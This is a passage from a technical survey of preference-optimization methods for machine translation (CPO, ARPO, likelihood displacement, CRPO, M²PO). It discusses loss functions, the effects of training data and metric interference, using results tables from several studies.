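Xu and Murray, two of CPO's inventors, and their colleagues proposed a different explanation in *X-ALMA* (2024). They built a translation model for 50 languages and found that CPO pushed the model's writing style away from that of the chosen translations, which they call over-rejection. The two translations in a pair often differ by only a few words, so penalising the whole rejected translation also penalises most of the words in the chosen one.

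The loss allows only part of this. A translation's log-probability is a sum over its tokens, each predicted from the tokens before it. If both translations open with the same words, those terms are identical and cancel in CPO's preference term. The problem can arise only after the first difference, when the same word appears in two slightly different contexts and training raises its probability in one and lowers it in the other.

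Their remedy, Adaptive-Rejection Preference Optimization (ARPO), multiplies the rejected translation's log-probability by a factor $\tau$ between 0 and 1:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ARPO}} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta \log \pi_\theta(y^c \mid x) - \tau\,\beta \log \pi_\theta(y^r \mid x)\big) - \log \pi_\theta(y^c \mid x),$$

$$\tau = \min\!\big(e^{\eta z} - 1,\; 1\big), \qquad z = \left|\frac{\log \pi_\theta(y^c \mid x)}{|y^c|} - \frac{\log \pi_\theta(y^r \mid x)}{|y^r|}\right|.$$

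Here $|y|$ is the length of a translation in tokens, so $z$ is the difference in average log-probability per token. With the authors' setting of $\eta = 1.5$, a difference of 0.1 gives $\tau \approx 0.16$, and the full CPO penalty applies once the difference reaches about 0.46. As $\tau$ approaches 0, the first term only rewards making the chosen translation more probable, and training becomes much like SFT. The measure is crude because two translations with no words in common count as similar if the model gives them the same average log-probability per token.

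Xu, Murray and colleagues compared training methods on six languages: Chinese, Estonian, Finnish, Georgian, Japanese and Korean. The xCOMET scores below come from a smaller version of the metric.

| Training | BLEU, out of English | COMET-22, out of English | xCOMET, out of English | BLEU, into English | xCOMET, into English |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 26.5 | 90.1 | 80.3 | 32.1 | 77.4 |
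| then DPO | 0.7 | 53.6 | 51.1 | 7.1 | 64.6 |
| then DPO with SFT term | 23.5 | 90.2 | 80.0 | 27.8 | 77.4 |
| then CPO | 22.2 | 90.2 | 79.9 | 26.5 | 77.0 |
| then ARPO | 27.8 | 90.6 | 81.3 | 32.2 | 78.4 |

CPO lowered BLEU by 4.3 points for translation from English and 5.6 points for translation into English, while scores on the neural metrics barely changed. The authors judged many of CPO's translations to be accurate but worded differently, with a few real errors hidden among the stylistic changes. ARPO avoided the drop in BLEU and scored best on all the metrics.

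This is good evidence that a weaker penalty helps, but less convincing evidence that similarity is the cause. In most of their pairs, the chosen translation was the human reference and the rejected one was the model's own output, which is close to the setting that made CPO collapse in the other study. For high-resource languages, they added pairs in which GPT-4o had revised the model's output. These pairs are the most likely to differ by only a few words, but the comparison mixes them with the reference pairs, so it can't show which kind caused the problem.

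### Likelihood displacement

Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, studied a related failure in DPO and similar methods, which they call likelihood displacement. The chosen response becomes less probable even though the loss is falling. The lost probability moves to other responses, which may be as good as the chosen one or much worse.

They showed this with a single prompt and one-word answers. When they trained the small model OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to 0.01 and "Yes" became more likely. In a more realistic test, they trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct to refuse unsafe requests, using pairs in which both responses were refusals for most prompts. The model's refusal rate instead fell from 74.4% to 33.4%.

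Their analysis traces the effect to the hidden states, the vectors that a model computes from the text so far before it predicts the next token. If $h(y)$ is the sum of these vectors over a response, their similarity score is

$$\text{CHES}(y^c, y^r) = \langle h(y^c), h(y^r)\rangle - \lVert h(y^c)\rVert^2.$$

A high score means that the rejected response resembles the chosen one inside the model, so lowering the rejected response's probability also lowers the chosen one's. The researchers tested the score by training models on groups of 512 pairs drawn from different parts of its range. The chosen responses lost more probability in groups with higher scores and gained probability in the lowest-scoring groups. Edit distance, which counts differences in the text itself, didn't predict the effect.

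CPO contains the SFT term that is supposed to prevent this. In the refusal experiment, adding that term to DPO stopped the refusal rate from falling, but training on only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-corrected similarity raised it more. The problem is still open for DPO itself. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex $f$-Divergences* (2026) describes a tendency to drive the probabilities of both responses to zero and looks for losses that avoid it.

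### Why the human references did the most damage

Over-rejection and likelihood displacement should both be worst when the two translations in a pair are similar. The translation results seem to show the opposite. Two samples from one model should be more alike than a human translation and a machine one, yet CPO did little harm with the model's own samples and collapsed when the human reference was always the chosen translation.

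The contradiction may be smaller than it looks. Two translations of one sentence mean roughly the same thing, so their hidden states could be close even if they share few words. Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues report neither hidden-state similarity nor changes in the probability of the chosen translations, so we can't tell from their results whether this happened.

Another explanation, also an inference, fits the pattern better. A human reference is probably much less likely under the model than the model's own output. If the reference's log-probability is 30 lower than the rejected translation's, CPO gives the pair a gradient weight of about 0.95, compared with 0.5 for two equally probable translations. Training can then shrink the gap by making the model's usual phrasing less likely, and the new phrasing may not resemble the reference. This would explain why, in the collapse, models trained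 to prefer human references produced translations that overlapped less with human references.

DPO should be less exposed, because its frozen copy of the starting model assigns the reference the same low probability. Every pair therefore starts with a gap of zero and a weight of 0.5. Consistent with this, *Earlier Tokens Contribute More* (2025) found that preference methods that, like CPO, use no frozen copy were unstable on data from outside the model and often made the model worse. Those experiments used general-purpose chat models, and all the methods did better with the model's own samples.

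### Later tests of the model's own data

Cui, Wang and colleagues (2025) ran the closest test in translation, in *CRPO*. They sampled 64 translations per sentence from ALMA-7B, a smaller relative of the base model, and compared ways of picking pairs. They also trained on the original CPO data from three systems. All the preference runs below used DPO with an SFT term, and the scores (multiplied by 100) are averages over the same ten directions.

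| Preference data | xCOMET | CometKiwi | COMET-22 |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 92.03 | 73.06 | 85.59 |
| three systems | 92.74 | 73.71 | 85.81 |
| own samples, best against worst | 92.51 | 73.87 | 85.94 |
| own samples, large quality gap only | 92.05 | 73.11 | 85.53 |
| own samples, CRPO selection | 93.11 | 74.62 | 86.18 |

The authors attribute the weaker result with three systems mainly to distribution shift, meaning that the training translations differ from what the model produces. The table supports this only in part. Pairing the model's best sample with its worst beat the three-system data on two metrics and lost on xCOMET, while keeping only pairs with a large quality gap hardly improved the model. The selection method therefore mattered at least as much as the source. xCOMET and CometKiwi were also used to select the pairs from the model's own samples, so COMET-22, which was not,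 is the fairer comparison.

CRPO's selection rule also complicates the explanation based on improbable references. It favours pairs in which the chosen translation is clearly better but the model assigns the rejected one a higher probability. These pairs worked best, so a low-probability chosen translation isn't harmful in itself. Only translations that the model would hardly ever produce may be harmful, and sampling rules those out.

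Evidence from other tasks is mixed. *CroCo* (2026) trained the multilingual model EuroLLM-9B on preference pairs generated by a different model, aya-3B. The gains were at most 1.7 points and often close to zero, whereas training on EuroLLM-9B's own outputs had helped in 10 of 14 settings. The authors conclude that the source of the data matters and its quality doesn't. This seems too strong because the outside data came from a smaller model.

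*InCo-DPO* (2025) found the opposite for a base version of Mistral, which learned more from the much stronger Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct than from its own responses. For models that had already been instruction-tuned, outside data was again worse. ALMA had already been finetuned for translation, so it is probably closer to those models. *SIMPLEMIX* (2025) found that a model's own samples help mostly on tasks with objectively right answers, such as mathematics, and make little difference on open-ended tasks. Translation is somewhere between these two kinds of task.

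Developers can still use human translations. *Tower+* (2025), a family of multilingual models that Rei and Guerreiro helped develop, uses preference pairs in which professional linguists have edited the output of an earlier Tower model. The edited version becomes the chosen translation, and the original becomes the rejected one. The chosen text therefore includes a human's corrections but keeps much of the model's wording. Such near-identical pairs also raise the concern about over-rejection, so the approach relies on unfamiliar wording being the bigger problem.

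Such corrections can go out of date. In *StalePO*, Dhaipule, Kharbanda and colleagues (2026) had human edits of an older system's translations. The edits were better in style than the output of their current 120-billion-parameter model, but worse overall. Plain DPO on the pairs of old and edited translations gained nothing. Their method lowers the probability of both translations in a pair, penalises any drop in the probability of the model's own original output, and limits how far each next-token prediction can move. For English to Hindi, it raised the share of segments passing all seven quality checks by 14.9 percentage points. Leaving out the token-level limit halved the gain to 7.4 points, and protecting the model's own output without the other two changes gained nothing. Even with the full method, accuracy fell by 5.4 points according to the automatic judge and 3.5 according to professional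 translators. The authors argue that CPO would be harmful on such data because it raises the probability of inferior translations, but they did not test it. They tested only SFT in its place, which gained 1.8 points.

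## Human ratings, metric reliability and later translation models

Almost all the evidence so far comes from automatic metrics. Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues didn't have anyone read the translations, so when CPO raised xCOMET-QE and lowered chrF, they couldn't tell whether the translations had become better or worse. Other studies fill part of this gap, including later ones by some of the same researchers.

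### How far the metrics disagree

By the estimates of Kocmi and colleagues, CPO's out-of-English lead over SFT on CometKiwi means that people would prefer CPO 85% to 90% of the time. But SFT leads by 3.28 points on BLEU, which by the same estimates means that people would prefer SFT almost 85% of the time. These predictions conflict, so at least one of them must be wrong for this pair of models.

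MetricX could be a tiebreaker because it is a neural metric that was not used to choose the training pairs. On WMT'22 translations out of English, the base model scored 1.83 on MetricX, where lower is better, and 28.28 on BLEU.

| Candidates | MetricX, SFT | MetricX, CPO | BLEU, SFT | BLEU, CPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| three systems | 1.77 | 1.64 | 28.91 | 25.63 |
| three systems without human reference | 1.81 | 1.78 | 28.77 | 28.55 |
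| base model's own samples | 1.80 | 1.69 | 28.37 | 27.74 |

CPO scores better than SFT on MetricX in every row. Removing the references eliminates most of its lead, as it did with CometKiwi. With the model's own samples, CPO keeps most of the MetricX lead and scores only 0.63 BLEU points below SFT, which is perhaps the best compromise of the three.

MetricX is not a very convincing tiebreaker, though, because it also improved slightly in the run that always chose the human reference, while every other metric fell.

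### The human evaluation by Xu and colleagues

Xu and colleagues collected human ratings for their CPO model. They drew 400 of the 1,875 Chinese-to-English sentences in WMT'22 and showed each one with two translations, one from the base model and one from the CPO model. Four bilingual speakers rated 100 sentences each, without knowing which model had produced which translation. On their scale, 0 meant nonsense, 2 meant partly preserved meaning with serious errors, 4 meant only minor problems, and 6 meant perfect.

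The average rating rose from 4.86 for the base model to 5.16 for the CPO model. The raters preferred CPO's translation for about 37.5% of sentences and the base model's for about 22%, and scored the rest equally. A split this uneven over some 240 untied sentences is very unlikely to be due to chance. But each sentence had only one rater, so there is no way to check how much the raters agreed.

CPO barely changed BLEU for translation into English overall (35.82 to 35.45), but for Chinese to English, BLEU fell from 25.46 to 23.23 while xCOMET rose from 89.88 to 91.65. People preferred the CPO model here, where the two kinds of metric disagreed, which is some evidence for trusting the neural metrics. This evidence covers only one translation direction, and overlap scores fell more in translation out of English, where nobody rated the output.

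The evaluation also left out SFT. In the same translation direction, SFT had raised xCOMET to 90.65, a little under half the gain from CPO, so the raters might have preferred that model to the base model too. Their ratings support CPO over no further training, but they don't show that the preference term adds anything to SFT that a reader would notice.

Human judgments can be hard to use as well. For the human-labelled part of their training data, Xu and colleagues had people compare translations by GPT-4 and Google Translate. For English to German, the evaluators preferred GPT-4 435 times and Google 418 times, with 203 ties. These labels had little effect on the trained model, and the researchers suspected this was because there were many ties and the evaluators were biased. In some cases, the researchers disagreed with the evaluators and thought GPT-4's translation was better.

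### Could metric bias explain CPO's gains?

Xu and colleagues also gave two indirect arguments that their model had really improved. The first was that its scores rose on metrics that weren't used to choose the training pairs. Scores on BLEURT, a neural metric outside the COMET family, rose in all ten translation directions, with the average going from 73.96 to 74.79 into English and from 75.02 to 76.04 out of English.

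The second was that SFT and DPO had failed to gain from the same data, which suggested that metric bias was hard to exploit.

The failures of SFT and DPO are poor evidence that the metric is hard to exploit. SFT failed only in translation out of English. Into English, it raised the xCOMET average from 86.74 to 88.40, 70% of the gain CPO made, and in the later study it improved the score out of English as well. DPO failed both into and out of English, but it improved substantially once Xu and colleagues added the SFT term, so its failure seems to reflect a problem with the training loss.

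### Metric interference

Guerreiro and Rei returned to this problem in a study of what they call metric interference. Pombal, Guerreiro and colleagues (2025), in *Adding Chocolate to MINT*, define it as using the same metric, or related ones, both to tune a system and to evaluate it. In their notation, the score under interference is

$$\hat{q} = \mathcal{M}\big(x,\; h(x; \mathcal{M}'),\; r\big),$$

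where $x$ is the source sentence, $r$ the human reference, $h$ the translation system and $\mathcal{M}$ the metric used for evaluation. The translation itself depends on $\mathcal{M}'$, which is either $\mathcal{M}$ or a metric that shares its biases. Interference is direct when a metric picks the final output, as in minimum Bayes risk decoding. It is indirect when the metric acts through the model's weights, and the authors put preference optimization in this group.

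Their main experiment used direct interference. For each source sentence, they generated 20 candidates with the translation model Tower-v2-7B and used a metric to select one by minimum Bayes risk decoding. These are the results for English to Chinese on WMT'23, with greedy decoding as the baseline. The xCOMET model here is smaller than the one in the CPO study.

| Decoding | COMET-22 | BLEURT | CometKiwi | xCOMET-QE | MetricX (lower is better) | chrF | BLEU |
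|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| greedy | 87.22 | 72.89 | 81.23 | 84.31 | 1.40 | 43.23 | 44.46 |
| selected by COMET-22 | 88.38 | 72.55 | 81.95 | 85.58 | 1.30 | 39.75 | 40.21 |
| selected by BLEURT | 87.06 | 74.33 | 81.65 | 85.41 | 1.29 | 38.91 | 39.14 |

Selecting by COMET-22 improved scores on most of the other neural metrics, including MetricX, and lowered chrF and BLEU scores. CPO had nearly the same effect on translation out of English. The improvement in MetricX scores therefore doesn't rule out interference as a cause of CPO's gains.

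Pombal and colleagues then looked at individual sentences. They first compared the 7B model with a 70B version, both with greedy decoding, because no metric had influenced that improvement. COMET-22 and chrF moved in the same direction for more than 70% of sentences. When they compared greedy decoding with selection by COMET-22, agreement fell to about 63%. The overall rate of disagreement had changed fairly little, but the disagreements were much more one-sided, with the two metrics disagreeing in COMET-22's favour in roughly 33% of all sentences. Even where chrF stayed the same, COMET-22 rose by almost 2 points on average.

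Evaluating with a different metric only partly solves the problem. When Pombal and colleagues selected translations with BLEURT, they found a similar but weaker distortion in the relationship between COMET-22 and chrF. This also weakens the BLEURT check by Xu and colleagues, since the two metrics correlate strongly (0.75 on individual sentences). Language models used as judges have the same problem. For Chinese to English, selecting translations with the judge model Prometheus 2 raised the judge's own score from 3.54 to 4.06 out of 5, but lowered COMET-22 from 81.58 to 80.78 and chrF from 49.80 to 46.99.

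The distortion also appeared in comparisons with human ratings. At WMT24, a version of Tower-v2 that selected its output with COMET-22 ranked first in all 11 language pairs by automatic metrics, but not by human ratings. *Tower+* reports that the system still placed first in 8 of the 11 pairs, so interference had exaggerated a real advantage.

Indirect interference looked milder. Pombal and colleagues trained Gemma-2B on 80,000 translation pairs from a pool of 10 million, chosen either at random or by one of three metrics. On each of these metrics, the model trained on that metric's selection scored highest. But filtered data also led to higher scores than random data on most metrics, including the lexical ones. Filtering with CometKiwi, for example, raised chrF from 24.36 to 26.57. This setup is close to SFT on metric-chosen translations, which also raised scores on both kinds of metric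 in most of the CPO study.

The authors expected indirect interference to be weaker in general, but they left testing preference optimization for future work. They cite the CPO study as having found effects similar to those of decoding with a metric. That study's out-of-English results look more like those of the decoding experiment than those of the filtering one, which suggests that an indirect method can still cause substantial distortion.

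### Which metric to trust when they conflict

The WMT24 human ratings also give some idea of which metrics are reliable under interference. Pombal and colleagues measured how closely each metric matched the human comparison for all pairs of systems that included the COMET-selected version of Tower-v2. They used soft pairwise accuracy, which equals 1 for a perfect match and also accounts for how confidently one system can be called better based on the metric scores and on the human ratings.

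| Metric | All system pairs | Pairs with other strong systems |
|---|---|---|
| COMET-22 (selected the output) | 0.828 | 0.678 |
| xCOMET | 0.820 | 0.648 |
| MetricX | 0.822 | 0.652 |
| CometKiwi | 0.822 | 0.648 |
| chrF | 0.596 | 0.456 |

COMET-22 was the most accurate of these metrics, even though it had influenced the translations it scored, and chrF was by far the least accurate. A fall in chrF is therefore weak evidence that CPO made translations worse. The gap between the two was much smaller for individual translations, where COMET-22 matched the human preference 49.6% of the time and chrF 45.5%, under a strict rule for ties. None of the metrics was very reliable when the competing systems were also strong.

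The researchers tried to correct the inflated scores by replacing each COMET-22 score with a prediction based on several other metrics. The method learns to make this prediction from translations that no metric has influenced. It raised accuracy slightly among the strong systems, from 0.678 to 0.685, and made practically no difference over all pairs. It doesn't replace human evaluation.

### What the same researchers did in Tower+

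In June 2025 Rei, Guerreiro and colleagues released Tower+. They kept a preference stage after SFT despite the problems with CPO. The translation data included professional linguists' corrections and their direct comparisons of translations.

For the rest, the model generated 24 translations of each source, and the team used minimum Bayes risk scores from COMET-22 to pick the best and the worst. To avoid the biases of a single metric, the team then checked that MetricX and the language model Llama 3.3 also ranked the supposedly better translation higher. Llama ranked the translations mainly on fluency and how well they followed the user's instructions.

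DPO improved translation quality little or not at all over SFT. Weighted preference optimization (WPO), a variant of DPO that gives more weight to responses the current model is likely to produce, worked better. In a test of each training stage on the 9-billion-parameter model, WPO improved translation, general chat and instruction following. A later stage of reinforcement learning on automatically checkable tasks did not measurably improve translation.

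The WPO result fits the evidence that CPO works badly when the chosen translation is very unlike the model's own output. But *Tower+* doesn't compare WPO with CPO, so it can't show whether the weighting would have solved CPO's problems. It also measures translation quality with xCOMET, MetricX and chrF. xCOMET is closely related to the metric that selected the pairs, and MetricX helped to check them, so some interference probably remains.

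On WMT24++, a test set that extends WMT24 to more languages, the 9B version of Tower+, a later translation model, beat the original 13B CPO model on xCOMET for German (92.87 against 91.53), Russian (82.19 against 80.85) and simplified Chinese (83.79 against 78.65). The two also differ in their base models and the rest of their training, so this comparison gives little evidence about the preference methods themselves.

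### Fluent translations with missing or invented content

A reward metric can also miss a specific kind of error. *M²PO* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested xCOMET and CometKiwi, the two neural reward metrics in the CPO study, on a benchmark of hallucinations and omissions. It used Gemini 2.0 Flash to measure coverage, the percentage of the source's content kept in the translation, and compared this with the metrics' scores.

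Both metrics identified very bad and nearly perfect translations. But between about 30% and 80% coverage, their scores did not rise steadily with coverage, and fluent translations with missing or invented content often scored well. The chosen translation in a training pair could therefore read smoothly but leave out part of the source.

Their method, M²PO, uses a language model to sort translations into four levels of faithfulness and multiplies each CometKiwi score by 1, 0.7, 0.3 or 0.1, depending on the level. A fluent translation with a score of 90 and a multiplier of 0.3 drops to 27, below a complete but clumsier translation with a score of 80. M²PO combines the adjusted score with the translation model's own average log-probability per token, which had followed coverage more steadily than the metrics did. The log-probability gets more weight as training proceeds.

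M²PO ranks eight candidates and forms four pairs: best with worst, second-best with second-worst, and so on. Standard CPO would use only the best and worst candidates. M²PO applies the CPO loss to each pair, with more weight on pairs with a larger difference in reward, and adds a loss for the overall ranking. The candidates came from GPT-4o-mini and the 9B translation model GemmaX2. Wang and colleagues trained on about 20,000 source sentences and reported these averages over six directions on WMT'23.

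| Training | Qwen3-4B: coverage | xCOMET | GemmaX2-9B: coverage | xCOMET |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 95.72 | 85.16 | 96.09 | 87.16 |
| SFT | 96.76 | 86.20 | 96.81 | 87.79 |
| CPO | 96.94 | 86.57 | 97.13 | 88.59 |
| M²PO | 97.50 | 87.14 | 97.87 | 89.67 |

Ordinary CPO beat SFT on both measures in all six directions, with both base models. The candidates included no human references, so this fits the earlier finding that CPO does better without them. CPO's preference pairs were selected using CometKiwi alone, so its coverage scores are fairly good evidence that it didn't beat SFT by leaving content out. The further gain from M²PO is harder to interpret, because language models judged faithfulness both when building its training data and when measuring coverage.

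### Preferences between translations with and without context

*Cross-Preference Learning for Sentence-Level and Context-Aware Machine Translation* later extended CPO to documents as well. The model translates each sentence twice on its own and twice with the preceding text. Standard CPO compares the translations within each pair. The new method also trains the model to prefer the best of all four to both translations from the other setting. This helps because context improves some translations and harms others, even when average scores with and without it are almost the same.

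With Qwen3-8B, CPO scored 87.51 on COMET-22 without context and 87.58 with it. The new method raised these scores to 87.99 and 88.06. A model given ordinary finetuning on the same additional data scored 87.15 and 87.19. The pattern was similar for Qwen3-4B and Llama-3-8B. COMET was also used to select the training pairs, so interference could account for part of the new method's gains of roughly half a point over CPO.
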